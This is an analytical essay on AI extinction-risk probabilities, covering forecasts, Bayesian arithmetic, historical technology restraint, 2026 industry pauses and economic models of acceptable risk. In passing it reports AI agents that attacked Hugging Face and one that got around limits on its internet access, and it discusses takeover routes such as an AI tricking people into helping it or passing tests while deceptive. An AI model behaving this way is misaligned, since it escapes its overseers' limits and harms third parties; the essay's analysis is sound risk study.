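The law of total probability shows how little a claim of the form "if anyone builds it" settles by itself. Suppose two people agree that a catastrophe has a 95% chance if somebody builds superintelligence this century and a 1% chance otherwise. One thinks there is a 60% chance that somebody will build it, so her overall figure is

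(60% × 95%) + (40% × 1%) = 57.4%.

The other expects a treaty to hold and puts the chance of building it at 20%, which gives

(20% × 95%) + (80% × 1%) = 19.8%.

If both became certain that superintelligence would kill everyone, their totals would rise only to about 60% and 21%, so nearly all of their disagreement is about what people will do.

The same calculation shows how strong a claim Yudkowsky's 99.5% is. Even if superintelligence were certain to be fatal, the figure would require about a 99.5% chance that somebody builds it in time to kill Roose before something else does. It therefore combines the book's claim with something close to Mechanize's claim that nobody can stop the technology. An argument about how AI systems acquire goals can't justify that second claim, which depends partly on what governments do. Someone can consistently hold both views and still campaign, because a small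 chance of success may be worth great effort when everyone's life depends on it.

According to Scripps News, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project said superintelligence would happen "unless we take deliberate steps to stop it". He was confidently forecasting what would happen if people did not act, which is compatible with any probability that they will.

### Abundance as a matter of course

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has argued for decades, most recently in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), that technology improves exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next. Computing has become steadily cheaper through several changes of hardware, and he extends this trend to predict human-level AI in 2029. He then expects AI to speed up progress in medicine, energy and manufacturing until most things people need are cheap. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argues in *The Intelligence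 Age* (2024) that AI gets predictably better with more computing power, so enough chips and energy will produce systems that help solve hard problems in every field and lead to great prosperity.

Neither Kurzweil nor Altman thinks abundance is completely automatic. Kurzweil discusses the dangers of AI and engineered viruses, and Altman warns that without enough infrastructure, countries could fight wars over AI and it could become a tool for the rich. Barnett and colleagues come closer to an unconditional promise. They expect full automation to bring material abundance, longer lives and perhaps an end to chronic pain, and conclude that people should be glad nobody can stop automation.

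Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe the main objections. One is that bottlenecks outside AI limit how fast an economy can grow, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. Rendall and colleagues also cite a forthcoming paper by Jens Jørund Tyssedal, who argues that AI cannot end scarcity because some goods are scarce by nature. However productive machines become, only one family can live in a particular house by the sea. An optimist can accept this and still say that cheap food, energy and medicine would be an enormous improvement.

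A harder problem for the optimists is that the trend they rely on, cheaper computing, would also continue in a world heading for an AI takeover or a surveillance state. The trend supports the forecast that AI will become powerful, but whether this turns out well depends on who controls AI, what it aims at and how people share the gains. Rendall and colleagues quote a more careful, conditional forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade "seems likely" if people keep scaling AI without agreeing to slow down. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't promise that this progress will be good.

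### Machines that can never get there

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith try to prove that AGI is impossible. They argue that human intelligence is an ability of a complex system made up of the brain and body in their surroundings. Such systems change their own structure and never return to the same state, so nobody can describe them with mathematics accurate enough to reproduce what they do. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no computer can match human intelligence, because computers can only carry out mathematical procedures. They also argue that a machine without a will of its own can't set out to rule anyone.

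Much of this is plausible. Nobody can predict the weather a year ahead, and a brain is harder to model than the weather. The weak step is the inference from "nobody can model the brain" to "no machine can do what the brain does". Engineers built aeroplanes without an exact model of a bird, and language models write essays and programs without being given equations for how a human writer works. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that these systems imitate text without understanding it or wanting anything. That may be true, but a system that can design a virus or break into a bank is dangerous even if it doesn't understand what it is doing.

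MIRI's contrary claim, that there is no ceiling at human level, relies on cases such as the board game Go. Within a year, AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Go suits machines unusually well because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the result is weak evidence about AI's prospects in politics or running a company. But it shows that human ability isn't a natural stopping point in every field.

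### From 5% to 99%

Bayes' rule measures how much evidence a near-certainty requires. A person's new odds for a claim are her old odds multiplied by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Someone who gives a claim a 5% probability has odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. A probability of 99% means odds of 99 to 1. To get from one to the other, she needs evidence that is

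99 × 19 = 1,881

times likelier if the claim is true. Eleven separate observations, each twice as likely if the claim is true, would be just enough. Someone who starts at 50% needs a factor of only 99, so part of any dispute about certainty is really a dispute about where to start.

Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of worrying behaviour in today's AI systems. Suppose each is twice as likely if their thesis is true as if it is false, and that the six are independent. Together they would be 64 times as likely, which would raise a reader's probability that the thesis is true from 5% to 77%. But the six are not independent, because the systems resemble each other and their makers use similar training methods, so the factor is much smaller. Barnett and colleagues would put it below one. The rest of the support for the thesis has to come from theory, much of which is unsettled, as Kraus's open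 questions show. The evidence is enough to make extinction a serious possibility, but far from enough to justify a probability of 99%.

Yudkowsky's record is a reason to be more careful with his figures. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, points out that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010, but adds that someone can be overconfident and a serial prophet of doom "and still be right". A failed prediction is good evidence that the forecaster's probabilities are too extreme, but much weaker evidence about whether AI systems will acquire dangerous goals.

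Mechanize's evidence also falls short of its conclusion. Simultaneous inventions are about equally likely whether or not governments could stop AI, so they barely change the odds that governments could. The failed bans support the argument somewhat, but successful bans count against it, and it is hard to list the technologies that people thought of and quietly dropped. The trend in computing is even weaker evidence that abundance is certain, since one would expect the same trend whether AI led to abundance or takeover.

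Landgrebe and Smith offer a proof that would need no further evidence if it were valid and its premises were true. But a reader who thinks the step from modelling the brain to matching its abilities has a 30% chance of being correct can't be more than 30% sure that the whole argument works. If that step fails, their conclusion could still be true for other reasons.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

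Forecasts about AI can affect AI because people act on them. The sociologist Robert Merton, whom Barnett and colleagues quote on simultaneous invention, also coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy". For example, a false rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail, because depositors rush to withdraw their money.

Rendall and colleagues fear something similar between the United States and China. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. If Chinese leaders conclude from such statements that America is racing, they have a reason to race too, and doing so would seem to confirm what the Americans believed. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so the forecast of a race could help to cause one. They may be wrong about China, since a secret programme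 would be hard to detect, and they acknowledge that being overtaken by a rival is a real danger. Still, the two governments will probably race if both expect a race, but may hold back if both expect restraint.

Drago suspects that Mechanize's essay works in the same way. It ends by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". He notes that few people can advance the most capable AI systems, and that Meta reportedly offered one researcher over a billion dollars. If many such people refused, progress would slow, so companies benefit when engineers believe that refusing is useless. He compares this to Karl Marx, who called revolution a law of history and still wrote a pamphlet to bring it about. The comparison doesn't quite show that Mechanize contradicts itself, because its founders could say that recruits only bring the same result sooner. It does explain why a company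 might want people to believe the essay, though that motive has no bearing on whether the essay is right.

Publishing a forecast can also make it wrong. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 60% if nobody gives a warning, and each ten points of published probability frighten people into precautions that remove five points. Publishing 60% would lower the true chance to 30%, and publishing 20% would lower it to 50%. Only a forecast of 40% would still be correct after people had read it. Yudkowsky and Soares hope for this kind of failure. If their book led to a treaty and everyone survived, critics might say they had been wrong, but nobody would have tested their claim, which is about what happens if somebody builds superintelligence.

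A trend shows what happens if people keep behaving as they have so far, so nobody can use one to predict an outcome that depends on their choices. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975 unless efforts at control succeeded. There are nine today. His fear was reasonable, and it helped to motivate the treaties that kept it from coming true.

### Has anyone stopped a technology before?

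Dozens of countries could have built nuclear weapons and chose not to. This weakens the main example Barnett and colleagues give of a technology that people couldn't resist. The example also causes difficulty for their critics, because the treaties limited how many countries own nuclear weapons but came too late to prevent their invention. If a single superintelligence could kill everyone, it wouldn't help to limit the builders to nine, the number of countries that have nuclear weapons.

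Restraint in biology comes closer to what campaigners want. In the 1970s biologists halted some experiments that combined DNA from different species until they had agreed on safety rules, and nobody is known to have cloned a human being. The halt was short, though, and cloning offers little profit or military advantage. *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* uses past restraint to argue against inevitability but acknowledges that the comparisons are imperfect. These examples refute the claim that people always build what they can, but they can't show that people would hold back from something as profitable as AGI.

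Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argued that people who fear a machine that could destroy humanity should at least consider not building it. At the time, many of them were focused on building a safe one first. Not building it is difficult in practice because every capable developer has to hold back. If five companies could build superintelligence and each had an independent 90% chance of holding back, all five would do so only 59% of the time. A treaty covering all five could improve those odds because their decisions would no longer be independent, but the whole agreement could collapse if one important country left.

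### The pauses of 2026

Before 2026, leading AI companies rarely stopped important work because of danger. In August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) says that its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved software tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

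Between these pauses, on 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down. But the evaluators were the only step Anthropic committed to taking on its own, and OpenAI promised to match it. Neither promised to slow down while its rivals carried on, which is what Barnett and colleagues would expect. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought an agreement to slow the race could be even harder to negotiate than Cold War nuclear treaties.

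Others refused to support a joint slowdown. President Trump kept saying that whoever wins AI wins, and Rendall and colleagues quote Meta's Mark Zuckerberg supporting "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". These refusals make a slowdown less likely, but they are political choices that voters or later events can change.

OpenAI's pauses show that a company can slow down when it thinks the danger is great enough, but they don't refute Mechanize's argument, which allows for delays. A much better test would be a pause that all the leading companies maintained for years while each could gain from breaking it, and no such pause happened in 2026.

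In November the Democrats won the US midterm elections decisively. NDTV reports that investors then worried about tighter scrutiny of data centres, and that in one day the Nasdaq index fell 5.5%, Nvidia 9.3% and the chipmaker AMD 17.3%. The fall suggests that many investors didn't regard the pace of AI development as fixed, though other news may have contributed, especially at AMD. Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill in June to halt construction of new data centres, but it had not become law.

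The commentators NDTV interviewed expected the election to have modest effects. Praveen Agrawal, who runs the Indian arm of the British bank OakNorth, thinks data centres already under construction will keep AI progress on track through 2028, and that projects planned for later are at greater risk. The investor Ritesh Malik doubts that sweeping laws will pass before 2029 because the White House opposes them, but he expects hearings and closer oversight. If they are right, and AI surpasses human researchers in 2027 as the AI Futures Project forecasts, the election may matter little. If AGI arrives nearer to 2050, the median forecast of the LEAP experts, several more elections will come first.

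## Whether these probabilities are good enough to act on

A government that could slow AI development has to judge whether the danger justifies the drawbacks of doing so. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that the published estimates can't help it decide. They object to a government restricting people's freedom because of a number that nobody can justify to the people affected, such as those who would lose access to open AI models. They accept people making such forecasts and companies using them privately.

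### Frequencies, theories and hunches

A car insurer can estimate a driver's risk from past accidents, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that its choice of which drivers to count might change the estimate by only 20% or so. To estimate the risk of extinction through AI, forecasters have tried counting extinct animal species, past economic revolutions and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

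With a tested theory, researchers can estimate the probability of something nobody has observed. Scientists have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts, and they can use the relationship between size and frequency to estimate how often a huge one happens. They also use data from nuclear weapons tests to help work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. AI forecasters have no comparable theory. Some assume that AGI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but that assumption is shaky and has no bearing on whether anyone could control AGI.

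The remaining basis for these probabilities is expert judgment. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The forecasters discussed scenarios such as AI cooling the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wiping people out. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they don't think it draws on knowledge that other people lack.

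Forecasters' track records aren't enough to decide whom to trust either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. An examiner would need around a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, or around a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure of telling them apart, so in practice nobody would detect the second forecaster's overestimates.

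They suspect that the published figures are too high, partly because people who believe AI will be enormously powerful are more likely to work on it. They mostly set aside reasons why the figures might be too low, because they think whoever wants restrictions must make the case for them. That may be a fair rule for political argument, but we can't use it to find out how large the risk is.

### Deciding without a number

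Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that governments already have to judge events with few precedents, such as whether a war will turn nuclear. Hickman worked for Metaculus, where forecasters put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021. They raised it to 70% on 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion, while some commentators were still confident it wouldn't happen. This is a good argument for using judgment when no formula exists. But the forecasters had far more evidence than anyone has about extinction, since Russia had seized Crimea in 2014 and its troops were massing at the border.

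Hickman also points out that people who refuse to give a number still rely on some view of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development as likely to increase the danger, and a reader commenting on their essay asked how they could know this if forecasts are so unreliable. A government that lets development continue is also betting that the danger is small enough, even if it never states a figure. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a court can acquit a defendant for lack of evidence without claiming he is probably innocent. That answer works if the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions, but people who fear extinction dispute that it does.

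Both sides see value in short-term forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor think predictions of test results or effects on jobs can be useful, because enough of them can be checked to show who forecasts well. Hickman wants to use them to find out whose understanding of AI is right. So far they haven't shown whose estimates of extinction risk to trust, since accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions was almost unrelated to people's estimates of long-term risk.

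### Which claims could turn out to be wrong?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, raised a related objection in September 2026. In the CNN report that Scripps News carried, she said that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, meaning that some observation could prove them wrong. Otherwise they resemble religious arguments. Claims about AI extinction vary a great deal in how falsifiable they are.

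| Claim | What could prove it wrong |
|---|---|
| AI will kill everyone within ten years | Anyone being alive in September 2036 |
| The chance of this is above 10% (Hubinger) | No single result |
| Superintelligence will come unless people deliberately stop it (Larsen) | Nothing, until somebody adds a date |
| AI could trick a person into making a deadly virus (Larsen) | Nothing decisive, but safe trials can measure how well AI deceives people and how much it helps in a laboratory |
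| A superintelligence would find methods that nobody has imagined (Soares) | Nothing short of building one |

Survival until 2036 would be only 1.1 times as likely if the true risk were 1% as if it were 10% (99% ÷ 90%), so it would barely count against Hubinger's estimate. Soares's claim is more troublesome, because it lets him keep his theory whenever a critic finds a flaw in a particular route to extinction. But the opposite claim, that people will always be able to keep control, has the same defect, since only a catastrophe could refute it.

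Khlaaf's own example shows why it is useful to examine one route at a time. Nuclear facilities keep their control systems off the public internet, which makes an attack much harder. She notes that the Stuxnet worm had to reach Iran's nuclear facilities on a USB drive. But that also shows a person can carry software into an isolated system, and Larsen thinks a clever enough AI could trick people into helping it.

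Falsifiability is a sensible requirement for a scientific theory but too strict for a precaution. A homeowner can't falsify the claim that her house has a 1% chance of burning down, but she still buys insurance. She can, however, consult fire statistics. For AI, the closest substitute for those statistics is evidence about the steps in a scenario that researchers can test.

### Should AGI wait two years?

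How accurate a probability has to be depends on the decision. For example, a government might have to decide whether to delay AGI by two years. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, stresses that waiting has a downside, because about 170,000 people die every day and a superintelligence might cure disease and ageing. If we assume, very optimistically, that AGI would end nearly all of these deaths as soon as it arrived, provided it went well, a two-year delay would mean about 124 million more deaths, or 1.5% of the world's 8.3 billion people. We also assume that AGI would kill everyone if it went badly, and that the delay would halve this risk.

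| Risk without a delay | Lives the delay saves on average | Lives the delay costs | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.2% × 8.3 billion = 17 million | 124 million | Go ahead |
| 5% | 2.5% × 8.3 billion = 208 million | 124 million | Delay |
| 25% | 12.5% × 8.3 billion = 1,038 million | 124 million | Delay |

These risks are close to the superforecasters' median, the AI researchers' median in 2023 and the safety leaders' median in 2026, though the last two medians also covered disempowerment. The choice flips at a risk of 3%, where half the risk equals 1.5%. A delay is better at both 5% and 25%, so the researchers and the safety leaders wouldn't need to resolve their disagreement to make this decision.

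The risk level at which delay becomes the better choice depends heavily on how much of the risk the delay would remove, which a p(doom) figure doesn't measure. If the delay removed only a fifth of the risk, the choice would flip at 1.5% ÷ 20%, or 7.5%, so at a 5% risk it would be better to go ahead. If the delay only let a less careful developer finish first, it might remove no risk, and then delaying would be a mistake at any risk level.

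The benefits people give up by waiting matter as much as the probabilities. If AGI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, 12 million people would die because of the delay, and waiting would be the better choice at any risk above 0.3%. The superforecasters' estimate is higher than that, so even someone who believed it should prefer to wait.

Counting future people has a similar effect, because extinction would also prevent them from being born. Giving 83 billion future people the same weight per person as the 8.3 billion alive today multiplies the loss from extinction by eleven, which lowers the flip point from 3% to about 0.27%. With trillions of future people, even a tiny reduction in risk could justify a very long delay.

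Bostrom's paper counts only people who are alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 years with it. Launching it immediately is then better than never launching it if

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. This doesn't mean anyone should launch at 96%, because waiting for a safer system may be better still. When Bostrom allows for that, the best delay is usually under ten years, unless the risk starts very high and safety research is slow. He would often move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before using it widely, because researchers could learn most from studying the finished system.

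In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. The 97% result also implies that it would be worth killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, because the average would rise from 40 years to 42. Hardly anyone would accept that trade. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he wouldn't defend counting only existing people as the correct view, but that it may be part of a better one.

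### When nobody knows the risk

A range of probabilities is sometimes precise enough to act on. Under the original assumptions, a government that puts the risk somewhere between 5% and 25% can choose the two-year delay without deciding which figure is right. If its range runs from 0.4% to 25%, it can't decide from the range alone, because the better choice flips at 3%.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates recommends showing the whole distribution of possible risks, because an average can mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. He thinks the risk of catastrophe is more likely than not below 3%. That is informative, but it doesn't mean a government should act as if the risk were that low. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the true risk is 0.4% and a 40% chance that it is 25%. The risk is then probably tiny, but the average is about 10%, which is high enough for the delay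 to save lives on average.

Another approach is to choose the option whose worst possible mistake is smallest, without judging how likely each estimate of the risk is to be right. If the risk is 0.4%, delaying loses 107 million more lives than going ahead. If it is 25%, going ahead loses about 913 million more than delaying. A government that considers both estimates will therefore delay. But if it considers only 0.4% and 5%, going ahead loses at most about 83 million more lives than delaying, which is less than 107 million, so it should go ahead. The choice depends on which estimates are included, and someone still has to judge that.

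Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that are compatible with many estimates of the risk and do some good even if it is negligible. Controls on dangerous materials are a plausible example. Eric Xing points out in the CNN report that instructions for chemical weapons are available online, but laws and policing of supply chains keep such weapons rare. Similar controls on biological materials would help against terrorists as well as AI. The reader who questioned Narayanan and Kapoor's essay added that a policy should also do well if the risk is high. These controls may not do well in that case, since a superintelligence might get around them.

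The precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something that could cause irreversible harm. It favours delay, which is reversible, unlike extinction. Bostrom objects that deaths during the delay are also irreversible. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness.

In one of his models, test results determine the length of the delay. Developers test the finished system repeatedly, launch it early if it keeps passing, and keep working on it if it fails. This approach depends less on anyone's first guess about the risk, but it requires tests that a deceptive system can't pass and decision-makers who will accept a bad test result.

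### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Economists have calculated the highest risk of extinction that would be worth taking for faster growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) assumes that AI raises growth in consumption per person from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. He also assumes that 1% of people die each year without AI, and that a year of life is worth six times what a person consumes in a year.

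The answer depends mainly on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At a level of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. At 2 or 3, the gains shrink so fast that even infinite consumption would add only a limited amount.

| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk: 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth, and AI halves the death rate |
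|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make a much bigger difference than riches because they don't lose value in this way. With infinite consumption and risk aversion of 2, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't affect death rates, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves them, because all the later generations would live longer too. This model allows only a choice between now and never, so it leaves out waiting until AI is safer.

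Jones also has a simpler model in which the risk of extinction builds up for as long as people use the AI. With risk aversion of 1 and a 1% risk each year, the best choice is to use it for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. At 2% a year, the best choice is never to start. Jones made up both risk figures as illustrations, and nobody could tell from present evidence which is closer to the truth. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor well, since a small error in the estimate can reverse the decision.

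Growiec and Prettner are far more cautious. With growth of 30% a year, a 3% discount rate and risk aversion of 1.5, they would accept an immediate extinction risk of no more than 0.28%. With risk aversion of 1, the limit rises to about 45%. The 0.28% limit depends heavily on how they measure consumption. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum they need to survive, so further growth can add almost nothing to their well-being. If the multiple were 50, the same formula would give a limit of about 9%.

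Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers spending on safety instead of stopping AI. He values a life at $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. He draws the risk at random from between 0% and 2%, varies how well the spending works, and repeats this ten million times. The best amount to spend averages 8% of GDP. It is zero in a third of the runs, where the risk is too small or the money achieves too little, but at least 1% of GDP in 65% of them. He reaches these figures without placing any value on future generations.

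### What governments and companies do with the figures

Politicians have reacted to these probabilities more often than they have used them in calculations. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower. In September 2026, politicians responded with alarm to Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate of 10%.

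Formal rules tend not to rely on estimates of the probability of extinction. California's law on advanced AI, signed in September 2025, concerns foreseeable risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, ties safeguards to what a model can do. OpenAI paused training in August and September 2026 in response to what its agents had already done. Other people can check abilities and incidents much more easily than a p(doom). But such rules work only if dangerous abilities or smaller accidents show up before a catastrophe, and people who fear a sudden takeover doubt that they will.

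The heads of several leading AI companies have put the risk at around 10% to 25%, as Growiec and Prettner note, and have kept building. In Jones's model, this can be rational for someone with risk aversion near 1 or someone who expects AI to lengthen lives a great deal. Someone with risk aversion of 2 who expects only faster growth would refuse any risk above 4.9%, but the companies can proceed without that person's consent. Jones told SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, that the entrepreneurs designing AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. The company heads may also believe that a rival would build it anyway, in which case stopping would remove little of the risk.
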